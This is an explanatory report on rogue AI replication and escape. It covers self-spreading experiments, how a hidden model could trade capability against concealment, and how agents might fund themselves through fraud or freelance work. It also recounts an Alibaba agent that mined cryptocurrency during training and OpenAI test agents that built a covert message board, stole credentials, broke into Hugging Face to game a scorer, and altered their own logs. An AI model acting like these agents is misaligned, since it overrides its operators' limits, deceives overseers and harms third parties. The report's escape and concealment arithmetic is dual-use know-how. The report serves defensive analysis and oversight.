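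A doubling time of days is slow for a worm, but if the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would still become a million after 20 doublings, or 60 days, assuming an endless supply of vulnerable devices and no removals. Doubling every three days means growing at a rate of ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 a day. The number of copies would fall if owners, manufacturers and internet providers cleaned or disconnected infected devices faster than that, so that the average copy lasted less than about 4.3 days. A slow replicator is easier to outpace than a fast one, provided that somebody is responsible for the devices, which is often doubtful for household electronics.

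### What the device experiments leave open

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits the researchers stated, alongside the objections. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the researchers regard the success rate as an upper bound on real-world success. The model directing the spread ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The researchers call the timing of the forecast a rough estimate and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

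Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, was much harsher, arguing that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate the headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that they had explicitly told the programs to spread, and that nothing protected the target machines. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a writer at The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

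As with the Fudan trials, the instruction to spread weakens the study as evidence of what a model would choose to do, but barely affects what it shows about capability. The missing login is a more serious weakness, because a real worm has to do a lot of breaking in. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their result an upper bound.

The separate server is the most damaging limit. Anyone who shut it down would have cut the worm off from the model that planned its next move, so the experiment had the kind of central off switch that Zhou and Freeman warn a real replicator would lack. The model that could spread was too large to run on the devices, and the experiments did not show that one small enough to fit could spread. The forecast amounts to predicting that one model will soon both fit on the devices and be able to spread. That is plausible given how fast small models have improved,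 but even a model with GLM-5.2's skill might struggle if it produced one token every two or three seconds.

### Capability against concealment

An AI trying to stay hidden would have to trade capability against the number of places it could run. Small models can run in a great many places, many of them unmonitored, but they are worse at the long, error-prone work of keeping themselves running. A frontier model is far more capable but can run in relatively few places, nearly all of which belong to organisations whose administrators or electricity bills could expose it. Nolan likewise argues that developers can more easily monitor and shut down models that have to run in data centres.

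Saxton's experiment suggests how weak the smallest models are. He ran the billion-parameter Gemma on the inexpensive computer, with 4 GB of memory, that runs part of his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices to control. It followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One person ran this test on one evening, using a model far smaller than those in Anthropic's spreading experiment. Still, a model that loses track of a three-item list would be unlikely to manage dozens of installation steps on an unfamiliar machine.

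Pooling small devices makes the model slow and fragile, which limits its use as a way out of the trade-off. A trillion parameters at half a byte each would need at least 125 boxes with 4 GB of memory, and in practice more, because each box needs some memory for other things. When each box holds a different piece of the model, losing any one stops the model unless another box has a copy of that piece. Suppose each box has a 99% chance of staying connected through a given day. All the boxes in a group of 15 would stay connected on 86% of days, but in a group of 125 they would do so on only 28%. Spare copies would help, but they would require more boxes and more traffic between them.

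How conspicuous a large model is depends on where it runs. Data-centre servers often hold eight processors, so a model that needs 13 would occupy two servers. In a small company, those might be the most expensive machines in the building, and somebody would ask what they were doing. In a data centre with 100,000 processors, the two servers' 16 processors would be 0.016% of the total. Because a capable model needs so much memory, it is more likely to run in places with the best records and the most skilled staff, but those places also run the greatest number of similar jobs.

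### How far open-weight models lag

For a given level of ability, a developer's power to cut off access works as a safeguard for roughly as long as it takes an open-weight model to match the closed one.

By late 2026, open-weight models were only months behind proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match the scores of proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

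Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used data from METR to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, based on the length of task a model can complete about half the time. By that measure, open models were about 4.4 months behind in September, and the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The report also cites an average lag of about four months on a general index of ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The length of task open models could manage was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is very uncertain, and Mozilla observes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

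The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

It isn't obvious which of these figures suits replication best. The cyber lag seems to suit an AI that has to break into machines, but the older Claude models in Palisade's tests mostly failed after the break-in, at steps closer to general software work. Adding three to seven months to the February 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in those tests, gives a date between May and September 2026 for an open-weight model of similar skill. GLM-5.2's success in Anthropic's simplified test fits that estimate, though repeating Palisade's test with the newest open-weight models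 would give much better evidence.

These lags describe the best open-weight models, which tend to be large. GLM-5.2 did not fit on the devices it was spreading to. A lag of three or four months between closed and open models therefore helps predict when a capable model will become impossible to recall, but not when it will run on a television box. Until then, whoever runs one needs powerful hardware, which they have to buy, rent or take from somebody else.

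### An agent that took its operator's compute

In at least one case, an agent took compute from the organisation that was training it. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes ROME, an open-weight model for agents that write and run code. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. ROME attempted these tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with limited outside access.

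Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal network resources, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins. The team at first treated this as an ordinary security problem, perhaps a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

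The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system records and records of the model's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent itself had started the actions behind the traffic. It had used some of the graphics processors for mining, which took capacity away from training and raised the team's costs. In another instance, it had opened a remote connection from a cloud machine to an outside address. None of the tasks had asked for or required mining or such a connection.

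The firewall alerts and the model's logs are independent records that agree, so they are good evidence that the agent did these things. They are much weaker evidence of why it did them. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools, which fits both a model that was collecting resources for later use and one that came across a familiar activity while trying out commands. The team's account does not describe the agent spending any coins or trying to keep a copy of itself running. It also does not include how many processors the agent diverted, so the case is not evidence of how much an agent could take before somebody noticed.

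The agent ran on its operator's machines, so the team could have stopped it at any point by halting the training run, but they first had to notice that something was wrong. The team writes that its first signal came from security monitoring, not from the training curves, the charts researchers normally watch to see whether a model is learning. The paper also describes a sandbox system with its own limits on network access, but the alarm came from the cloud provider's separate firewall, outside the system that ran the agent.

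Processor use alone would probably not have revealed the mining, because training clusters are normally busy and a processor looks much the same whether it is mining or training. The network traffic stood out because a training job has no reason to communicate with a mining service. An agent that used spare processors to run more copies of itself, and sent nothing outside, could have been harder to spot. To detect it, the operator would have had to compare what each processor was running with a record of what it was meant to run.

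### Who notices missing compute

The owner of a hijacked cloud account may also notice the intrusion on the bill. At an assumed price of $2.50 per processor per hour, an intruder running a trillion-parameter model on two servers with eight processors each would add $40 an hour, or $960 a day. For a small business that normally spends a few hundred dollars a month, this would multiply the monthly bill within a day or two, and the business would notice if it had set up spending alerts. A company that spends $10 million a month on computing would see an increase of about 0.3%, well within normal variation.

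A small model on a single cheap machine might cost a few dollars a day and go unnoticed, but it would be far less capable. A large model could hide best in the accounts and clusters of organisations that already use a great deal of AI. Those organisations cannot rely on unusually high total usage to detect it, so they have to match each running job to a person who requested it. The same records would expose an agent like ROME that takes processors from its own operator.

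## Could an AI pay its own way?

An AI that rents its hardware needs somebody to pay the bill. If it had its own income, it could keep paying after its operators withdrew their support.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes published at METR in November 2024, makes the main quantitative argument that this could happen on a large scale. They describe a cycle in which agents outside human control earn money, spend it on compute and run more copies, which earn more money. Their main example of income is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send a payment. They estimated that agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The population could then grow to thousands or even millions of "human-equivalents", a unit of AI labour that matches one person's work.

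Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to growth on this scale. They also judged that authorities would probably fail to find most of the computing clusters if the agents hid them competently. METR has since given the scenario a lower priority, but each step in the cycle can be checked against newer figures.

### The fraud arithmetic

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from business email compromise at $3.05 billion in 2025, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. A 5% share would have been worth $147 million in 2023, $139 million in 2024 and about $152 million in 2025.

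A 5% share reaches $200 million only in a market of at least $4 billion, so METR's "hundreds of millions" holds only if much of the fraud is never reported to the FBI, which is likely. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that the true cost of online crime in 2025 was over seven times the FBI's total. If business email fraud were under-reported to the same degree, 5% of it would exceed $1 billion. But the multiple covers all online crime, and companies may report a missing six-figure payment more often than individuals report a small scam.

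Renting one data-centre processor for a year at $2.50 an hour, the price assumed earlier, costs $21,900. If the agents spent all $152 million on processors, they could rent about 7,000. A trillion-parameter model on two eight-processor servers uses 16, so they could run about 435 copies. If each copy served 50 agents, there would be almost 22,000 agents. Working 168 hours a week, they would put in as many hours as about 90,000 people working 40 hours a week.

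The figure of 50 is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. Still, a population in the thousands follows fairly easily from METR's premises. Unless compute became much cheaper, a million human-equivalents would require about $1.7 billion a year on the same assumptions, or 55% of all the business email fraud losses reported to the FBI.

### Would fraud income grow with the number of copies?

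Criminals can end up with less than their victims lose, because banks can sometimes freeze the money first. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze payments in 3,900 incidents and succeeded with $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The success rate was about 61% for domestic payments ($507 million of $833 million), which implies about 52% for international ones. Freezing works well when victims report quickly, but most stolen money never goes through the process. The bureau received over a million complaints of all kinds that year, and the frozen money equals only about 3% of total reported losses.

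Large-scale fraud would also produce a lot of evidence. The average business email complaint in 2025 involved a loss of about $123,000, so $152 million would take about 1,240 successful frauds a year, more than three a day. Each one leaves a victim and a receiving account, and one report can protect the next victim. In March 2025 the recovery team had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a house buyer in Missouri. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank contacted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

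Reported losses from business email compromise barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while losses from all online crime rose from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. AI writing and voice tools improved greatly over those years, so losses from business email compromise should have grown too if more and better fraudulent messages brought in proportionately more money. Companies may have become more careful, or criminals may have moved to easier targets. In either case, new copies of an agent would partly compete for the same payments, so doubling their number would less than double their income.

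The FBI attributes $30.3 million of the 2025 losses, about 1%, to frauds involving AI. That is probably an undercount, since victims often can't tell whether an AI wrote an email. The figure also includes frauds by people using AI tools, not just any by an AI agent working alone.

Agents wouldn't have to stay in one market, though. Reported losses from investment fraud almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.6 billion, and victims linked $632 million of that to AI. Criminals using AI in investment fraud alone therefore already take more than four times the sum in the recomputed METR example. The number of copies has only a weak effect on income from any single kind of fraud, but total criminal income is large enough to support many agents if they can collect and keep it.

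### Turning money into compute

Banks and some cloud providers require a legal identity, which an AI does not have. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes acknowledged that this might keep an AI from buying processors, but thought basic identity checks would probably not stop a capable agent. Every model tested failed RepliBench's identity check in 2025, but the UK AI Security Institute expected later models to do better. Qu and colleagues think agents would have significant trouble using traditional banks and less trouble using digital currencies.

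None of these sources treats identity checks alone as a dependable barrier. Experience with human impostors supports this view. The FBI has identified dozens of companies deceived by North Korean IT workers who posed as ordinary remote employees, though organised groups of people ran that scheme.

A provider can also notice something wrong after a customer signs up. A bank may reverse a payment made with stolen money, or a victim's complaint may lead police to the account that paid for a server. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that earns enough to cover its costs still depends on a particular host or account, and that shutting down either can disable the agent however much money it has. Money would help an agent replace copies that defenders remove, but only while companies keep accepting its payments.

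### Earning money lawfully

Lawful work would attract far less attention from police. The best evidence on whether AI can do it comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which used 240 projects that human professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. The projects included architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators judged each project, and the majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the human's.

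In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or a video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A success rate is still a poor guide to income. Manus's successes in 2025 were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. That is half its success rate, because it tended to succeed on cheaper projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

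To make money, an agent also has to earn more than it spends. Qu and colleagues write the condition for breaking even as

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries),

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools and services, renting servers, making payments and repeating failed work.

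An agent with a 41.3% chance of completing a $200 project would earn an average of $82.60 per attempt. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of new input to Fable 5.2, $40 per million tokens of output and $0.20 per million tokens of input that the system has already processed and stored. Suppose an attempt uses two million tokens of new input, one million of output and 50 million of stored text, because the agent rereads its history at every step. That would cost $66, leaving $16.60. With twice as many tokens, the agent would lose about $49 per attempt. At the 2.5% success rate of 2025, average revenue would be $5 per attempt, and almost any serious attempt would lose money. Fable's score came from a high-effort setting, which generally uses more tokens.

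The benchmark leaves out much of what a freelancer does to get paid. The agents received a complete brief and didn't have to find a client. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required talking to the client. The freelancers they recruited had an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform Upwork. A new agent would start with no record, and would soon have a bad record if it failed on 59% of its projects.

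The benchmark also values each project at what a person charged for it. Once honest freelancers can use the same model, they will compete with one another, and the price of the work will fall towards the cost of running the model. An agent acting against its operators would have no advantage over these freelancers, and it would have to hide what it was. Unless it ran an open-weight model, it would also have to buy access from a company that could close its account.

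Simpler work needs less skill but pays very little. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. They also mention a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and those costs would have about $32 a week left over, so it would take a long time to save enough for a second server.

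### AI-run shops

Several experiments have tracked the income and spending of an AI-run business over months. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase. Newer models, better tools and a rule requiring Claude to check costs before quoting a price largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London.

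Claude still depended heavily on people. Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface, so a person had to approve every purchase. Staff also stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, who had begun to tire of pressing for discounts by the time results improved. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a similar vending machine talked it into giving away its entire stock.

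Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, went on to larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that humans could do much better than AI at running a vending machine, though he conceded that shops and cafés were harder. Even on a simple buying task, when about 25 journalists sent requests at the same time, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made.

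The Stockholm café is the clearest case of compute costs exceeding income. Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about its first month the café took $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000. Some of that was set-up costs, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Set-up costs can't explain the results in November, when the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the day's revenue on many of them, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

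A café is an unrepresentative test of an AI's earning power because it has to pay rent and needs people to make the coffee. An agent trying to support itself would more likely sell something digital, but the mistakes in ordering and record-keeping would hurt an online business too. Models have also improved much faster on the Remote Labor Index than at running the cafés, which suggests that completing a well-described job is easier for current models than running a business that has to find its own customers.

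### Agents with money, and who can freeze it

An agent may not need to earn money if someone has already given it some. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Labs' shop there began with $100,000 and a three-year lease for its agent, Luna, to manage. Slashdot's item describes the shop as losing money quickly in September. Yet at the $40 an hour estimated earlier for two rented servers, $100,000 would keep a trillion-parameter model running for more than three months. An agent that can spend a large business budget without approval could therefore use it to pay to run elsewhere.

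An agent's access to ordinary money is fairly easy to cut off. The company that owns the account can cancel the agent's card or lower its limit, and the bank can freeze the balance. According to Lichtenberg, Luna's employees formally work for Andon Labs, so a company is also responsible for their wages. Spending limits and approval rules can block a payment before the money leaves, but recovering it after a transfer depends on how quickly somebody notices. The FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately.

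Cryptocurrency is harder to control. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the funds, and Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a wallet through the currency's own rules. If the developer also has the key, they can still withdraw the funds. If only the agent has it, defenders have to act where the agent tries to spend or exchange the money. Exchanges can freeze customers' balances, and Tether and Circle, the companies behind the largest dollar-backed tokens, can freeze tokens at a particular address. Payments on most cryptocurrency networks are also public, so investigators can follow them, though they may not know who owns an address.

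These powers have clear limits. Criminals evidently collect a great deal of cryptocurrency, which was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, over half the total. But an agent that needs compute has to pay a company that owns hardware, and that company can refuse the payment or close the account.

### Money as a substitute for access

An agent needs money to run only if it rents or buys its hardware, not if it runs on its developer's servers or on hijacked machines. Most of the agents in the population that METR imagined would rent or buy, because stealing thousands of data-centre processors for a year without anyone noticing would be very difficult.

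For smaller numbers of copies, buying compute is one way to get it, but not obviously the easiest. An AI would need customers or victims to earn money, a wallet or a bank to keep it, and a company willing to sell to it. Freezing its funds would stop the copies on rented servers when the next bill came due, but would not affect a copy running on a company's own cluster under a valid login.

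## How far do credentials carry an AI agent?

An agent with someone else's credential, such as a password, key or token, can use an account that a person has already opened and paid for, so it doesn't need its own money or identity. The most complete record of what agents can do with other people's credentials comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another.

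### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. In each task the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it relied on isolated environments to contain the models. It intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access.

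Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board that agents had set up inside an internal service that supplied software packages. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 agents active on it when the attack began to grow quickly, over 90% joined in.

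About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

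### An attack for a test score

The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. ExploitGym estimates that in 30–40% of the target programs, the specified flaw cannot be used to retrieve the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They then spent most of their effort on ways to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have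 passed by submitting theirs on the first night, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. The two explanations overlap. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

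The same exercise found that 66 of the 100 were more broadly interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Agents often had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help, and joined hoping to find something useful. This is close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and it arose from the narrow goal of a test score.

The agents' behaviour fits less well with a drive for self-preservation. Many volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a large remaining budget was reluctant to end its run early, but others persuaded it to do so for the group's benefit. An AI can evidently accumulate access without valuing its own survival much, so a defender who looks only for signs of self-preservation could miss such an AI.

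### From a message board to administrator rights

The table shows when the agents first had each kind of access and how long that was before 19 July, when an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| What the agents had | Date | Days until the alert |
|---|---|---|
| A message board | 12 May | 68 |
| An exposed Hugging Face credential | 13 May | 67 |
| Internet access through the package service | 26 May | 54 |
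| Administrator rights over the package service | 26 June | 23 |
| A new message board, after a clean-up | 8 July | 11 |
| The 14 Hugging Face credentials used in the July attack | 10 July | 9 |
| The ability to run commands on Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 8 |
| Administrator-level access at Hugging Face | 12 July | 7 |

The message board began when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package service, and they used it to post messages without exploiting any flaw. A search for stolen credentials at this stage would have found nothing wrong. Shared credentials also make investigation harder, because investigators can't tell which agent did what from a log that records only the account name.

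The agents extracted internal data from Hugging Face 19 hours after the discovery of the 14 credentials and ran their first command there about 11 hours later. The alert came nine days after the discovery. Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials before July. One did so on 13 May while looking for a file, and others found six more on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July break-in.

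People at OpenAI noticed problems during the 68 days between the first message and the alert. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about two weeks after the first message. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and to the board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had knocked out the package service, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

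OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face began. The main failure was what people did with the warnings. The leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance, although their colleagues had seen it in May.

### The clean-up that did not last

OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. The service came back online early on 6 July after a rebuild that incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not yet understood what the board and the internet access meant for containment. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

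Revoking the shared credential did not prevent this, because the new board did not depend on it. The clean-up also could not remove anything the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, and later found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. It thinks this probably made it easier for agents to think of a message board during the tests. The agent that started the main July board did not know of any earlier one, and seems to have thought of the idea itself after concluding that its task was impossible.

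A company that restarts the same model on the same tasks after an incident should expect similar behaviour, even if it has deleted every message and replaced every password. This is unusual in incident response, because a company that has removed a human intruder's accounts and files can reasonably treat the next intrusion as new.

### How the two companies found out

The alert on 19 July concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems and had no obvious link to Hugging Face. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI credential store and created a new administrator account. The alert was correct, but it was of limited use because people took hours to act on it. OpenAI has since told responders to pause activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

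Hugging Face, the victim, had reacted almost a week earlier. An AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts flagged the attack, which took place largely over a weekend. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted internal data. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible.

Hugging Face then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Commercial models' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack data, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. This also kept all the credentials in the log within the company.

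On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. Credentials leave evidence in at least two places, the system that issued them and wherever the intruder keeps them, and neither company could see both until they shared their findings.

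### What outsiders could check

The independent investigation covers only part of this timeline. OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data Wijk and colleagues reviewed dates from 7 July or later. They could establish the scale of the board and the agents' reasons for joining the attack. Only OpenAI has reported the first message on 12 May and the alert on 19 July, so outsiders have not confirmed the 68-day delay between them. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

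OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July in its report, whereas Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working ones. The discrepancy has little effect on the rest of the story, since one valid credential is enough to enter an account.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors that took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them, and they could not run the research model that drove the attack.

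The investigators' data covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents also altered small parts of the records of their own actions, which the investigators detected in about 7% of transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that some of their judgement calls in drafting were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

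Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. But Wijk and colleagues examined the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. An ambiguous prompt is therefore an unlikely explanation for the attack.

### Why one credential often leads to others

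An agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the platform. These let the agents publish files, as any customer can, but gave them no access to the company's internal systems. To get further, the agents also had to exploit previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They then collected the company's own credentials, including ones for its private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging service. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

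Access spreads like this because programs have to log in to other programs. A program that processes data may need to read from a storage service and write to a database at night, when nobody is there to type a password. Administrators therefore keep the credentials where the program can reach them, and an intruder who controls the program can usually reach them too.

Large organisations often keep their credentials in a central store, which makes them easier to protect and replace. But a credential for the store may give access to everything in it. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July came from such a store. Administrator credentials carry a similar risk because an administrator can create new accounts. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

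A simple model shows what a defender gains by limiting this spread. Suppose each credential leads, on average, to *m* new ones. If *m* is less than 1, the expected total from one starting credential is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m).

If each credential leads to an average of *m* new ones, 14 starting credentials would grow to an expected total of 28 when *m* is 0.5 and 140 when *m* is 0.9. Once *m* reaches 1, the expected total is limited only by the number of credentials that exist. A company can therefore contain a leak without making every credential harmless, as long as most of them lead nowhere. The average can mislead, though, because a few credentials, such as those for central stores and administrator accounts, may lead to hundreds of others and so need the strictest limits.

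Narrow permissions limited what agents could do in some cases. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials belonging to a single Hugging Face machine. It could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. At OpenAI, agents obtained tokens on 9 July that were valid for a year. Their first attempts to turn that access into administrator rights failed, but they succeeded four days later by another route.

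When Hugging Face revoked credentials on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noticed that theirs had stopped working, and one reported this to the board. Others assumed the fault was temporary and decided to wait.

The effect of the revocation is hard to judge because the attack had already lost most of its strength. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board had all stopped running at once. All 11 agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause, but think some external process probably ended the runs. If so, an event that nobody intended as a defence may have slowed the attack more than anything the defenders did.

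### Agents that refused

Some agents read the board and declined to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop transfers of private data. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that, for ethical reasons, chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

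In another case, an agent found it could use an email account and asked the board for consent to write to a dataset's owner and request access. A second agent vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. Both agents were using a hacked machine at the time, so they evidently objected more to deceiving a person than to breaking into a computer.

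Concerns like these rarely changed what agents did. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but continued because the task was impossible or because other agents were already taking part in it. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent wrote "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorisation.

Any agent could post under any name, so the name on a message proved very little about who had sent it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted as another, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. The agents had in effect issued credentials to one another, but at least one of them acted on a signature without checking it, as people often do.

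None of the agents in the transcripts alerted a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some concluded that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it. A company can't rely on its agents to report one another, at least without giving them a clear instruction and somewhere to send the report.

### What the agents did without

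Neither report describes agents earning or spending money. OpenAI was already paying for their compute, and the outside services they used were free, open to anyone, or on somebody else's account. The few explicit trades that Wijk and colleagues found among agents were exchanges of favours.

The reports don't describe any human accomplices. Some agents applied for access to restricted datasets and received it in a few cases, so a dataset's owner may have helped without knowing that the applicant was software. Agents tried to open new Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI has not found any attempts that succeeded. This resembles the RepliBench results, in which models failed identity checks. The agents had little need for new accounts, because exposed credentials gave them access to accounts that people had already opened.

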